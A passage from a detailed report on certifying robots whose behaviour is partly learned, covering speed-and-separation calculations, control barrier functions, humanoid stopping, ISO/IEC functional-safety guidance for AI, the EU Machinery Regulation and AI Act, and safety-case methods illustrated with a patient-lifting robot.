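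Two methods let people and robots share a space while the robot is moving. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it within the contact limits. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before it can reach anyone. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or a fence will often be better for faster work.

### How far apart must they be?

The minimum distance has to cover how far the person can walk before the arm stops, how far the arm can travel towards the person, and a safety margin. A simple version of the calculation is

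S = u(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C

where S is the minimum distance, u is the person's walking speed, v is the arm's speed, T is the reaction time, a is the arm's deceleration and C is the margin. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 m.

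Suppose the arm is moving towards the worker at 1 m/s. It takes 0.15 s to react and 0.4 s to brake, so it stops after 0.55 s. In that time the worker can walk 0.88 m. The arm travels 0.15 m before it starts braking and 0.20 m while braking. With the margin, the minimum distance is 1.48 m.

| Arm speed | Person's movement | Arm's movement | Margin | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.24 m | 0 m | 0.25 m | 0.49 m |
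| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.35 m | 0.25 m | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 1.10 m | 0.25 m | 2.87 m |

The safety function can also use the measured distance to calculate the highest speed it will allow. If the worker is 1 m away, the arm can approach at up to 0.56 m/s, whatever speed the learned controller commands. At an arm speed of 1 m/s, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the required separation, so a vision system that took half a second longer to detect the worker would add 1.3 m.

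### Control barrier functions

Separation monitoring of this kind can waste a lot of time, because it assumes that anyone nearby is walking straight at the robot. A control barrier function offers a less abrupt way to enforce a limit. It is a number, h, calculated from the current situation, which is positive when the robot is safely within the limit and zero at the limit itself. The controller may use only commands that satisfy

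rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. Suppose h is the spare distance between the robot and a person, and γ is 2 per second. If the spare distance is 0.5 m, it may shrink at up to 1 m/s. At 0.1 m it may shrink at only 0.2 m/s, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A robot that starts within the limit will therefore stay there, provided that its motors can always deliver a permitted command.

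At each step, the software chooses the permitted command closest to the one the robot would otherwise have used. This doesn't depend on where the original command came from, so a developer could put the same filter after a learned policy.

Parma and colleagues calculate h by predicting how close the person and the arm would come during an emergency stop, then subtracting the 25 cm margin. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, and the software updates it 500 times a second. One version of the controller lets the arm swerve freely to avoid the person. The other slows the arm along its path and limits how far it can swerve. Parma and colleagues compared both with conventional separation monitoring in simulated runs of 15,000 seconds (just over four hours), using the same recordings of a person's movements.

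| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional separation monitoring | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, free to swerve | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier function, slows and swerves within limits | 789 | 92.9% |

A lap took about six minutes with the conventional controller and 19 seconds with the version that slows down. The version that can swerve freely was faster than both, but it missed more than a third of its planned points and swung into the operator's workspace. On a real arm, the mean distance from the planned path was 1.1 cm for the version that slows down and 2.3 cm for the one that can swerve freely.

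These productivity gains are impressive, but the evidence on safety is weaker. In a test on the real arm, the arm was sometimes still moving towards the person when the separation was below the minimum, because the person had sped up too quickly for it to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin to deal with this. They don't report how often it happened with each controller, so the study can't establish that the faster controllers are as safe as the conventional one.

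Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is too strong, because the guarantee assumes that the person moves roughly as predicted and that the software finds a permitted command within the 2 milliseconds available. The software failed to do so in 0.0004% of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and the arm repeated its previous command. One repeated command is probably harmless, but an assessor would want to know whether several can occur in a row.

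The software also ran on an ordinary computer processor, and Parma and colleagues don't calculate a performance level for it. An integrator could add a certified conventional stop as a backup, but if that stop used the same cautious distances as before, it would bring back many of the delays the barrier function was meant to avoid. The arm followed a fixed path in these tests, so the filter's effect on a learned policy is still untested.

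### Harms that a limiter can't detect

Suppose a patient has a fractured left hip, and the nurses know they must support the patient from the right. A robot that learned from patients without fractures lifts this one by the left side. It stays within every limit on speed and force but still badly hurts the patient.

Distance limits don't help because the robot has to touch the patient. Force limits are also less useful than in a factory. A 70 kg patient weighs about 690 N, almost 14 times the force allowed for the robots that need only PL b. Any force limit that lets the robot lift the patient also lets it injure them. The contact limits for industrial robots are also a poor guide to how much force a broken hip can withstand.

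Factories have a similar problem when the harm happens after the product leaves the building. If a robot learns to leave out one of the bolts that hold a car seat in place, the missing bolt endangers the driver who later buys the car, not the workers around the robot. Limiting the arm's speed doesn't reduce that danger.

A hospital could add a safety rule for the broken hip. A nurse would enter which side was injured, and conventional software would block any attempt to lift the patient by that side. This would be good protection, but only against hazards that someone has thought of. The robot would also need to recognise which side it was touching, probably with a trained vision model, in which case a learned component would be performing a safety function.

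A limiter can still make errors in the learned objective less dangerous. Suppose the robot gives pressure a weight w of 0.1, when the nurses give it 1.5. With a fixed ceiling on pressure, the robot may still lift heavy patients faster than the nurses would, but it can't press harder than the ceiling allows. An assessor could rely on the limiter to prevent crushing and ask for separate evidence that the robot lifts each patient correctly.

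### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is not always safe for a robot that is holding a patient. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires an industrial arm to hold a safe position if the power fails, which would be sensible for a lifting robot too. But a patient hanging halfway between the bed and a chair can't stay there for long, so the robot must also be able to lower the patient safely, even when part of the robot has failed.

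Stopping a walking robot safely is an even more basic problem. Engineers distinguish a Category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, from a Category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts it. Both normally leave a bolted-down arm harmless, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because safety engineers usually assume that a machine without power is safe.

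To find out exactly where certification fails, researchers built a small work cell around a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. The robot carried one-inch cubes between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop command by radio. An assessor can evaluate these parts by ordinary methods. But in place of the two contactors, the humanoid has balancing software, for which nobody has established a failure rate. Without one, an assessor can't calculate a performance level for the whole safety function. The robot's onboard computer isn't safety-rated either.

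The humanoid can't stop instantly when it receives the command. If it has one foot in the air, it must usually finish the step, and stopping too sharply could knock it over. The robot took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. Ding and colleagues put the whole system's worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, assuming normal radio delays. If the radio takes the full 192 milliseconds permitted before the system treats the connection as lost, their figures add up to 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell, even before allowing for the robot's movement.

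Ding and colleagues also cut off communication in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the 95% upper limit on the probability of failure is still 22%. They leave measurements of reliability and stopping distance to a later study. Even after stopping, the robot has to keep balancing, so a software fault a minute later could still make it fall.

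Companies are already moving humanoids closer to workers. One example is Digit, which Agility Robotics makes for warehouses and factories. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes an emergency stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that a separate safety controller provides functions at PL d. But the controller's rating doesn't establish how reliably the robot stays balanced.

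Earlier versions of Digit had to work behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility designed the new Digit 5 to work without them. The robot can stop or sit down when people come near, and sitting seems especially sensible because a seated robot has less far to fall. It uses AI to detect people, and NVIDIA, which supplies computing hardware for the detection system, says third-party certification is still to come.

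Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours. Even if there had been no dangerous failures in that time, the 95% upper limit on the dangerous failure rate would be about one in 22,000 hours, far above the one in a million hours that PL d allows. Barriers also protected people from the earlier models, so those hours provide little evidence about how safe the robots are without barriers.

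ISO is drafting a safety standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they use legs or wheels. According to ISO's proposal for the new standard, the existing ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots. As of June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft under review, so a maker can't yet certify a robot against a published version.

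Work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), published by Novanta, a company in the working group. If the group keeps to that timetable, the standard will appear in mid-2028. That would be quick compared with the revision of ISO 10218, which took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report. The group wants to specify safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. This allows new methods of balancing, but makers will still need evidence that their methods work. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe.

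ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves medical robots to other standards. A humanoid that lifted hospital patients would therefore need a different standard. A second part of ISO 25785 will cover installing the robots for particular applications.

China's plans are broader. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). The ethics standard responds to the growing use of humanoids in settings such as homes and elderly care, and would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before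 intimate physical contact. These are proposals to write standards, so they don't yet give the maker of a lifting robot any requirements to test against.

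## What rules apply when the learned part performs a safety function?

No published machinery standard yet gives complete requirements for a learned part that performs a safety function, such as deciding when a robot must stop. From January 2027, EU law will require a notified body to assess some of these parts before sale. Which parts need this assessment depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the law does not define.

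### Why trained models fit IEC 61508 badly

Suppose the factory arm that hands brackets to a worker has a camera and a neural network instead of a light curtain. The network stops the arm when it detects a hand too close to the gripper.

IEC 61508 requires the maker to write down what a safety function must do, then trace each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. This works for a light curtain, which must stop the arm when something interrupts a beam, because a reviewer can find the few lines of code responsible. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for recognising a hand in a million pixels, so developers train a detector on thousands of labelled photographs instead. The reviewer can still read the detector's code, but it only multiplies and adds numbers, and it would be the same however well the detector worked.

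The main international guidance on this problem is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469. Its list of difficulties in checking AI starts with the "non-existence of an a priori specification". Another is that engineers can't separate one behaviour from the rest, so retraining the network to recognise gloved hands may make it worse at recognising bare ones. Tests also cover only a tiny share of the possible images, and performance can drift when the factory changes its lighting or uniforms.

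IEC 61508's numerical failure-rate targets cover only random hardware failures. A frozen network's mistakes are systematic, because the same image always produces the same answer, but developers measure them as error rates. If a network missed one hand in 1,000 and a hand came too close ten times an hour, it would miss a hand about once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times more often than PL d allows.

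The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 treats AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. It therefore gives assessors little guidance on a learned component that performs a safety function, such as a trained hand detector.

### Three classes of technology, six levels of use

ISO/IEC's approach depends on how well engineers understand the technology and what they use it for. Class I technology is simple enough to develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can still identify the properties the system needs and methods of achieving them. For Class III, engineers can't identify such properties and methods.

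The level of use depends on how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | It is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A network stops the arm when it detects a hand |
| A2 | It is part of the safety system but can't make decisions automatically | A network warns a technician that a safety camera's lens is dirty |
| B1 | Engineers use it only during development, and it can make decisions automatically | A program sets the stopping distance in the finished controller |
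| B2 | Engineers use it only during development, and it can't make decisions automatically | A program suggests test cases for an engineer to approve |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned policy often pushes the arm to its force limit |
| D | It is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A certified limiter fully isolates the learned policy |

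Class I technology can follow the existing standards at any level. Class II technology in a safety function needs extra requirements suited to its use, such as tests on the training data. For Class III technology in a safety function, the 2024 report gives no set of methods known to reduce the risk enough. At level D the AI needs no functional safety requirements of its own, because the conventional parts provide the protection.

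Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose the patient-lifting robot has a pressure limiter that misses one excessive squeeze in 10,000. If the robot's weight on pressure, w, is 1.5 and it reaches the limit once a month, the limiter will miss a squeeze about once every 833 years. If w is 0.1 and the robot reaches the limit ten times a day, the limiter will miss one about every 2.7 years. The limiter is equally reliable in both cases, but the robot relies on it far more often with the lower weight.

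ISO/IEC also divides the making of an AI system into three stages, with acceptance criteria for each: collecting data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs. These stages suit learning from demonstration well. For the lifting robot, an assessor could check that the recordings include heavy patients, then examine how reliable the nurses are assumed to be, and finally test which lift the robot chooses.

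### Where an inferred reward would fit

An inferred reward function would usually be at level C. The lifting robot, for example, uses its reward to choose between fast and slow lifts, while a conventional limiter caps the pressure. If engineers used the inferred w to choose the cap, the reward would also be a development tool, at level B. A learned limit that determines when the robot stops would be at level A1.

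A learned objective can perform a safety function when no limiter can prevent the harm. If a robot must avoid lifting a patient by a broken hip, and only its learned objective determines which side it uses, that objective performs a safety function. An assessor should treat it as A1 even if the maker calls it a convenience feature.

The technology class is harder to settle. A reviewer can check a weighted sum of lifting time and pressure by hand, which suggests Class I, but existing standards have no method for deciding whether 25 demonstrations justify a weight of 1.5. ISO/IEC notes that compliance is easier to show when a model rests on a known scientific relationship. Physics provides one for an arm's braking distance, but not for how much time a nurse would give up to reduce pressure.

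Class II therefore seems right for a short, readable reward function, with regret bounds and alignment tests as the extra methods, but only if the assessor accepts the assumptions behind those methods. A large network that copies nurses without a stated reward would be closer to Class III, so its maker would have a strong reason to keep it out of the safety function.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can set them. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. In BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, Part 2 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together, which should help because the two groups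 have tended to work separately.

But the series is late for anyone designing a robot now. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026) was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

### What counts as a learning safety component in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025), a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. Some early summaries give 14 January.

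The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that always need an independent assessment. Two of them involve "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers safety components sold separately, such as a camera unit that stops any robot connected to it. The other covers machines with such a system built in, though the notified body examines only that system.

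Both categories also require the system to perform a safety function. If an arm learns how to hand over brackets but a conventional light curtain stops it, neither category applies, no matter how often the arm learns. If a network decides when to stop the arm, it may need to be assessed by a notified body.

Makers of safety components that learn can't avoid an outside assessment by fully applying harmonised standards, although makers of some other risky machines can, as the European Commission (2026) told its machinery experts. Lawmakers reserved this stricter treatment for categories that carry a serious risk and meet at least one further condition. Two of the possible conditions, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, clearly fit machine learning.

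The lack of standards may last for some time. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records a request for new standards covering AI safety features. A representative of the European standards bodies told the meeting that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines use AI-based safety systems.

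The patient-lifting robot would normally go through the medical-device procedure instead. As a machine, it would still have to meet any machinery safety requirements that are more specific than the medical ones.

### Limits on learning, and records of it

Several of the Machinery Regulation's duties apply whether or not a notified body is involved. The maker must set the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

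This leaves very little room for teaching a safety function on the factory floor. Suppose the risk assessment for the bracket arm requires 1.48 m between the arm and a person when the arm moves at 1 m/s. Workers who are used to the robot stand closer, and the arm learns from their demonstrations that 1 m is enough. The control system must block that change. It could allow a change to 2 m, as long as the longer distance created no other hazard.

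The risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards that arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. If workers will teach a robot, its maker must consider the tasks they might plausibly demonstrate, including handing over a screwdriver point first. The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

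The record-keeping rules have two different periods:

- The machine must be able to log interventions and new versions of its safety software, and keep each log for five years after the upload.
- If a self-evolving machine has a software-based safety system, it must record data on that system's safety decisions and keep the data for one year.

A maker who uploads a new version of the safety software every week would have about 260 versions in the log after five years. A hand detector that makes 30 decisions a second, eight hours a day, would make 216 million decisions in a year of 250 working days. The regulation doesn't specify how much detail to keep. A record of every stop, with the images from just before it, would help an investigator, but it would omit the most important cases, in which the network should have stopped the arm and didn't.

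The European Union requires the records only so that a maker can prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions do not give an injured worker the right to see the records.

Retraining can also change who is legally responsible. A factory that made a "substantial modification" to a machine would take on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the maker didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. If the factory taught the arm to hand over screwdrivers and had to add such a guard, it could be responsible for a new conformity assessment. It probably wouldn't be if a plastic cap on the screwdriver solved the problem.

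### Is a frozen model self-evolving?

Most trained networks stop learning before installation. Very few safety components will therefore need a notified body if only continued learning counts as self-evolving, but nearly every one with a trained network will if earlier training counts too.

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrow reading, because a frozen network no longer evolves and engineers, not the machine, controlled its training. If every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would also add nothing to the phrase "using machine learning approaches". The Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems that ensure safety functions in general, so lawmakers apparently narrowed the wording on purpose.

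The recitals, which explain a law's aims, give some support to this reading. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2023) reproduces one about machinery that "can learn to perform new actions" and become more autonomous. That sounds like learning in use. But the recital describes advanced machinery in general and doesn't define the two categories. It also concludes that the law should cover the risks of new digital technologies, which include frozen networks.

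Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes the broad view. It argues that the risk comes from behaviour that was learned rather than programmed, whenever the learning took place. On this view, a pretrained network that detects faults in a machine is self-evolving even if its parameters never change after training. Intertek sells assessments of machinery and AI, so this reading would bring it more work. It also refers to "expert interpretations" without naming any experts.

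Intertek's safety argument is still good. A robot that learned the wrong stopping distance from 25 demonstrations is just as dangerous after its maker freezes the learned part. Freezing keeps earlier test results valid, which justifies making later assessments easier but not skipping the first one.

The two readings have the following consequences for a factory robot.

| Robot | Only continued learning counts | Any trained model counts |
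|---|---|---|
| It learns its task, and a conventional system stops it | No notified body | No notified body |
| Its stop system learns once and is then frozen | No notified body | Notified body |
| Its stop system retrains itself every week on new demonstrations | Notified body | Notified body |
| Engineers retrain its stop system every week and install a frozen version | Unclear | Notified body |

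The last row shows a weakness in the narrow reading. If "self" means that no person is involved, a maker could avoid the notified body by having an engineer approve each weekly update with one click. A more sensible test would be whether the maker sells the robot intending its safety behaviour to keep changing.

Weekly updates would be awkward even with a notified body. The body can examine a design, approve the maker's quality system or check each machine. Examining each updated design would mean 52 examinations a year. Approving the quality system is more practical, but the notified body would then rely on the maker's own tests of each update.

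The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but the experts writing it have struggled to agree. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) reported that 41 people had joined the subgroup on AI safety functions and software. Five months later, the Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted that the subgroup's leader had drafted a text for the others to comment on because of the "wide variety of positions".

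IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, tracks this work in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission's machinery experts endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, none of them about AI safety functions. The editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on that subject. One of the four chapters explains the five-year log, but not the rule about the learning phase.

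The complete guide was due by the end of 2026. It won't be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means. With less than seven weeks until the rules apply, a maker who relies on the narrow reading takes a considerable legal risk. If an authority or court later disagrees, every machine sold without the assessment will have been on the market unlawfully.

### How the AI Act now treats machines and medical devices

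The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI, such as managing risks, checking the training data, keeping logs, providing for human oversight and reporting serious incidents. Under the Act as adopted, AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment.

The dispute over frozen models therefore also affects who meets this test. If a frozen stop system doesn't need a notified body under the Machinery Regulation, it wouldn't count as high-risk. The same could be true of the patient-lifting robot if regulators left it in the lowest class of medical device, which needs no notified body.

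The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed how these duties apply to machinery by moving it to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts and that Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must cover the AI Act's main technical requirements, as well as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

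Medical devices stay under the AI Act itself, but with a later start date. The law firm Cooley lists the old date for AI in products as 2 August 2027 and the new one as 2 August 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines are due on combining the AI Act with other product laws |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone AI, such as systems used in hiring |
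| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in medical devices and other products, and the machinery delegated acts must apply by this date |

A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk medical robot before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A robot that learned from nurses once could stay exempt for years, but it might lose the exemption if its maker kept retraining it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, which could affect public hospitals.

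The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. AI performs a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so automation and performance optimisation don't count on their own. The lifting robot's maker could say that the learned reward only makes lifts quicker and more comfortable. But the definition also includes any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people. A robot with the wrong w would injure patients while its software ran as designed, and the maker might argue that nothing had malfunctioned. A court would probably reject that argument because the robot would be failing at its task, but the wording could have been clearer.

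### Avoiding double regulation, or leaving a gap?

Lawmakers made the change because machinery makers faced two overlapping sets of rules. The Council promises greater legal certainty and more consistent rules in an announcement that the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished as *Artificial Intelligence*. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, explains that a maker should now need one conformity assessment for a machine and its AI safety component instead of two. Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

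Because of the overlap, it was unclear whether a manufacturer would need separate notified bodies for machinery and AI. When an Irish representative asked the European Commission about this in April 2025, the Commission had no definite answer. Two assessors could also have given conflicting instructions about the same network.

The main objection comes from trade unions. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They argue that the amendment leaves such machines without AI-specific protection until the delegated acts apply, and that nobody knows how completely those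 acts will reproduce the AI Act.

They also argue, correctly, that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The amendment's recitals list three provisions that let a maker combine the AI checks with existing risk and quality procedures. Lawmakers kept that approach for medical devices, with extra guidance and a power to remove overlapping requirements, so they could have tried it for machinery too.

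But the gap is smaller than Ståhl and Romani suggest when they write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, the regulation will require a notified body for self-evolving safety systems, one year of decision records and limits on what a machine can learn. A position paper from their own confederation, the ETUC, credits the regulation with addressing unpredictable AI in safety functions. Their complaint is much stronger if the forklift's braking system doesn't count as self-evolving. If it does, the missing record in their example would be illegal, though the driver still couldn't demand to see it.

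The regulation lacks detailed rules on training data, which matter a great deal for a machine taught by a few demonstrations. If makers had to check whether the data represent the people the machine will meet, they could discover that a set of recordings includes no heavy patients. Makers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards in the meantime, but these are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared and that the rest were still in development.

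The delay is also shorter than the two years the unions emphasise. The Act's duties for AI in machinery would not have started until August 2027 anyway, and the amendment postponed those for medical devices by a year too. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its new rules no later than medical devices. The larger risk is that the Commission misses it, because the duties for medical devices will start automatically on 2 August 2028, while those for machinery will start then only if the Commission has finished writing them.

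## What would a complete certification case contain?

The law determines who assesses the patient-lifting robot, but the maker still has to persuade the assessor that the robot is safe enough, usually with a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

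Suppose the maker claims that the robot never presses on a patient harder than a fixed limit. The evidence is 600 lifts of dummies fitted with pressure sensors. The argument is that the dummies match the weights and body shapes of the hospital's patients. One assumption is that a dummy's padding spreads pressure as human flesh does. If that assumption is wrong, the claim could be false even though every measurement was correct, so a good safety case states its assumptions where a critic can find them.

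### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues developed AMLAS at the University of York. It covers one machine-learning component at a time and has six stages, all of which depend on written requirements. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes York's later guidance, which applies at the level above, to whole systems.

| Stage | What the developers do | Written requirement they need |
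|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role | Safety requirements for the whole system |
| 2. Requirements | Set measurable targets for the component, then check them by expert review or simulation | The component's share of the system's requirements |
| 3. Data | Specify what the data must contain, collect separate sets for training and testing, and log each decision | The measurable targets |
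| 4. Learning | Train several models, choose one and record why | The measurable targets |
| 5. Verification | Have an independent team try to break the model with data its developers haven't seen | The measurable targets, each with at least one check |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test it in the whole system and log its errors | Safety requirements for the whole system |

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which a car must recognise stop signs. One system requirement is that the detector finds a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. In stage 2, engineers translate this and two other requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure. The safety argument depends on the assumption that engineers identified the original requirements correctly, which has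 to be proved in the safety case for the whole car.

For the lifting robot, an engineer could write the requirement "peak pressure stays below the limit in every lift" and take it through all six stages. This is much harder for "the robot chooses the speed that a good nurse would choose", because measuring it requires the right speed for each patient, which only nurses can supply. If the maker takes those speeds from the recordings that trained the robot, the same recordings are used both to define the requirement and to test whether the robot meets it.

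Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to write concrete requirements for rare events such as accidents. They recognise the temptation to leave requirements implicit in the data, but warn that this is a serious problem for such events.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Engineers design the reward function in stage 4 and record it in a log, so here too a person has written the objective. The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random missions, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 missions that started close to an obstacle, the figures were 57.6% and 23.5 steps,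 so it failed verification. Even the random missions don't firmly establish that it meets the 60% requirement, because a 60.8% success rate over 500 missions is compatible with a true rate of 57%.

An apparent error in the paper also shows an advantage of writing objectives down. The printed reward formula subtracts a negative cost, which would give the vehicle ten points for hitting the obstacle. The low collision rate suggests that this is only a misprint. Any careful reader can spot it in the formula, but the equivalent mistake would be far harder to spot by watching 25 recorded lifts.

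### UL 4600, and ideas from robotics and aviation

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision. The first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case and a hazard log but no particular design process. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". Developers still use the standard, and *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with the newer ISO 5083.

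UL 4600 suits a learned objective better than AMLAS does, because the maker doesn't have to translate every safety requirement into a target for the model. According to the text on GlobalSpec, a library of standards, makers should also consider the effects of incomplete or biased training data. But somebody still has to write down the claims, the hazards and the conditions of use. The standard also doesn't cover the risks of human supervision, which matter a great deal for a robot that a nurse has to watch and stop if necessary.

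Bharadhwaj proposes a check that doesn't need a complete written objective. Human auditors watch the robot work, mark each short stretch of behaviour as acceptable or not, and publish the percentage marked acceptable for each task on a specification sheet. This would work even for a robot that only copies nurses. However, this percentage ignores severity, so a lift with 99 good stretches and one in which the patient falls would score 99%. Bharadhwaj also wants auditors to replace the reward function during training when they see bad behaviour, but concedes that nobody could supervise a robot for hours or days.

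For aviation, *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes four levels of scrutiny, based on how much harm the software could do and how much authority it has. An applicant who is unsure of the level must choose the stricter one. A lifting robot that could kill a patient would be at the second-highest level or above. The applicant must justify six areas: the algorithm, the simulated environment, the simulated aircraft or other agent, its actions, the hazards and any updates. The reward function is not a separate area, so a machine that infers its reward function from demonstrations would need a seventh.

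### Six claims about the lifting robot

Suppose the maker wants to certify the robot for moving adults between bed and chair in one hospital, on fully staffed wards, with a nurse at the bedside. From the nurses' recordings, the maker has inferred that w, the weight on pressure, is between 1.2 and 1.8. The safety case could rest on six claims:

1. The nurses who gave the demonstrations were competent and agreed with one another.
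2. The demonstrations cover the situations in which the hospital will use the robot.
3. The remaining uncertainty about the nurses' objective can't cause serious harm.
4. Written rules limit the known hazards.
5. Trials support the claimed failure rate.
6. Later teaching stays within approved limits.

The first two depend on the demonstration record. The recordings are part of the specification, so an assessor should be able to review them as closely as a written specification.

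### Were the nurses competent, and did they agree?

For each recording, the record should state the nurse's qualifications and experience, the ward's staffing, and whether the nurse thought afterwards that the lift went well. It should also state how practised the nurse is at steering the robot, because someone with twenty years on the wards may still be clumsy with its arms. A practice task with a known score would measure this. The record should also show how many recordings each person made, since one person made nearly all the recordings for the gallbladder robot.

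Measuring agreement takes some care. Suppose two nurses each decide whether to lift 100 patients fast or slowly, and they agree on 90. If each would lift 85 of the patients fast, they would agree on 74.5% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, shows how far they improve on chance:

(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

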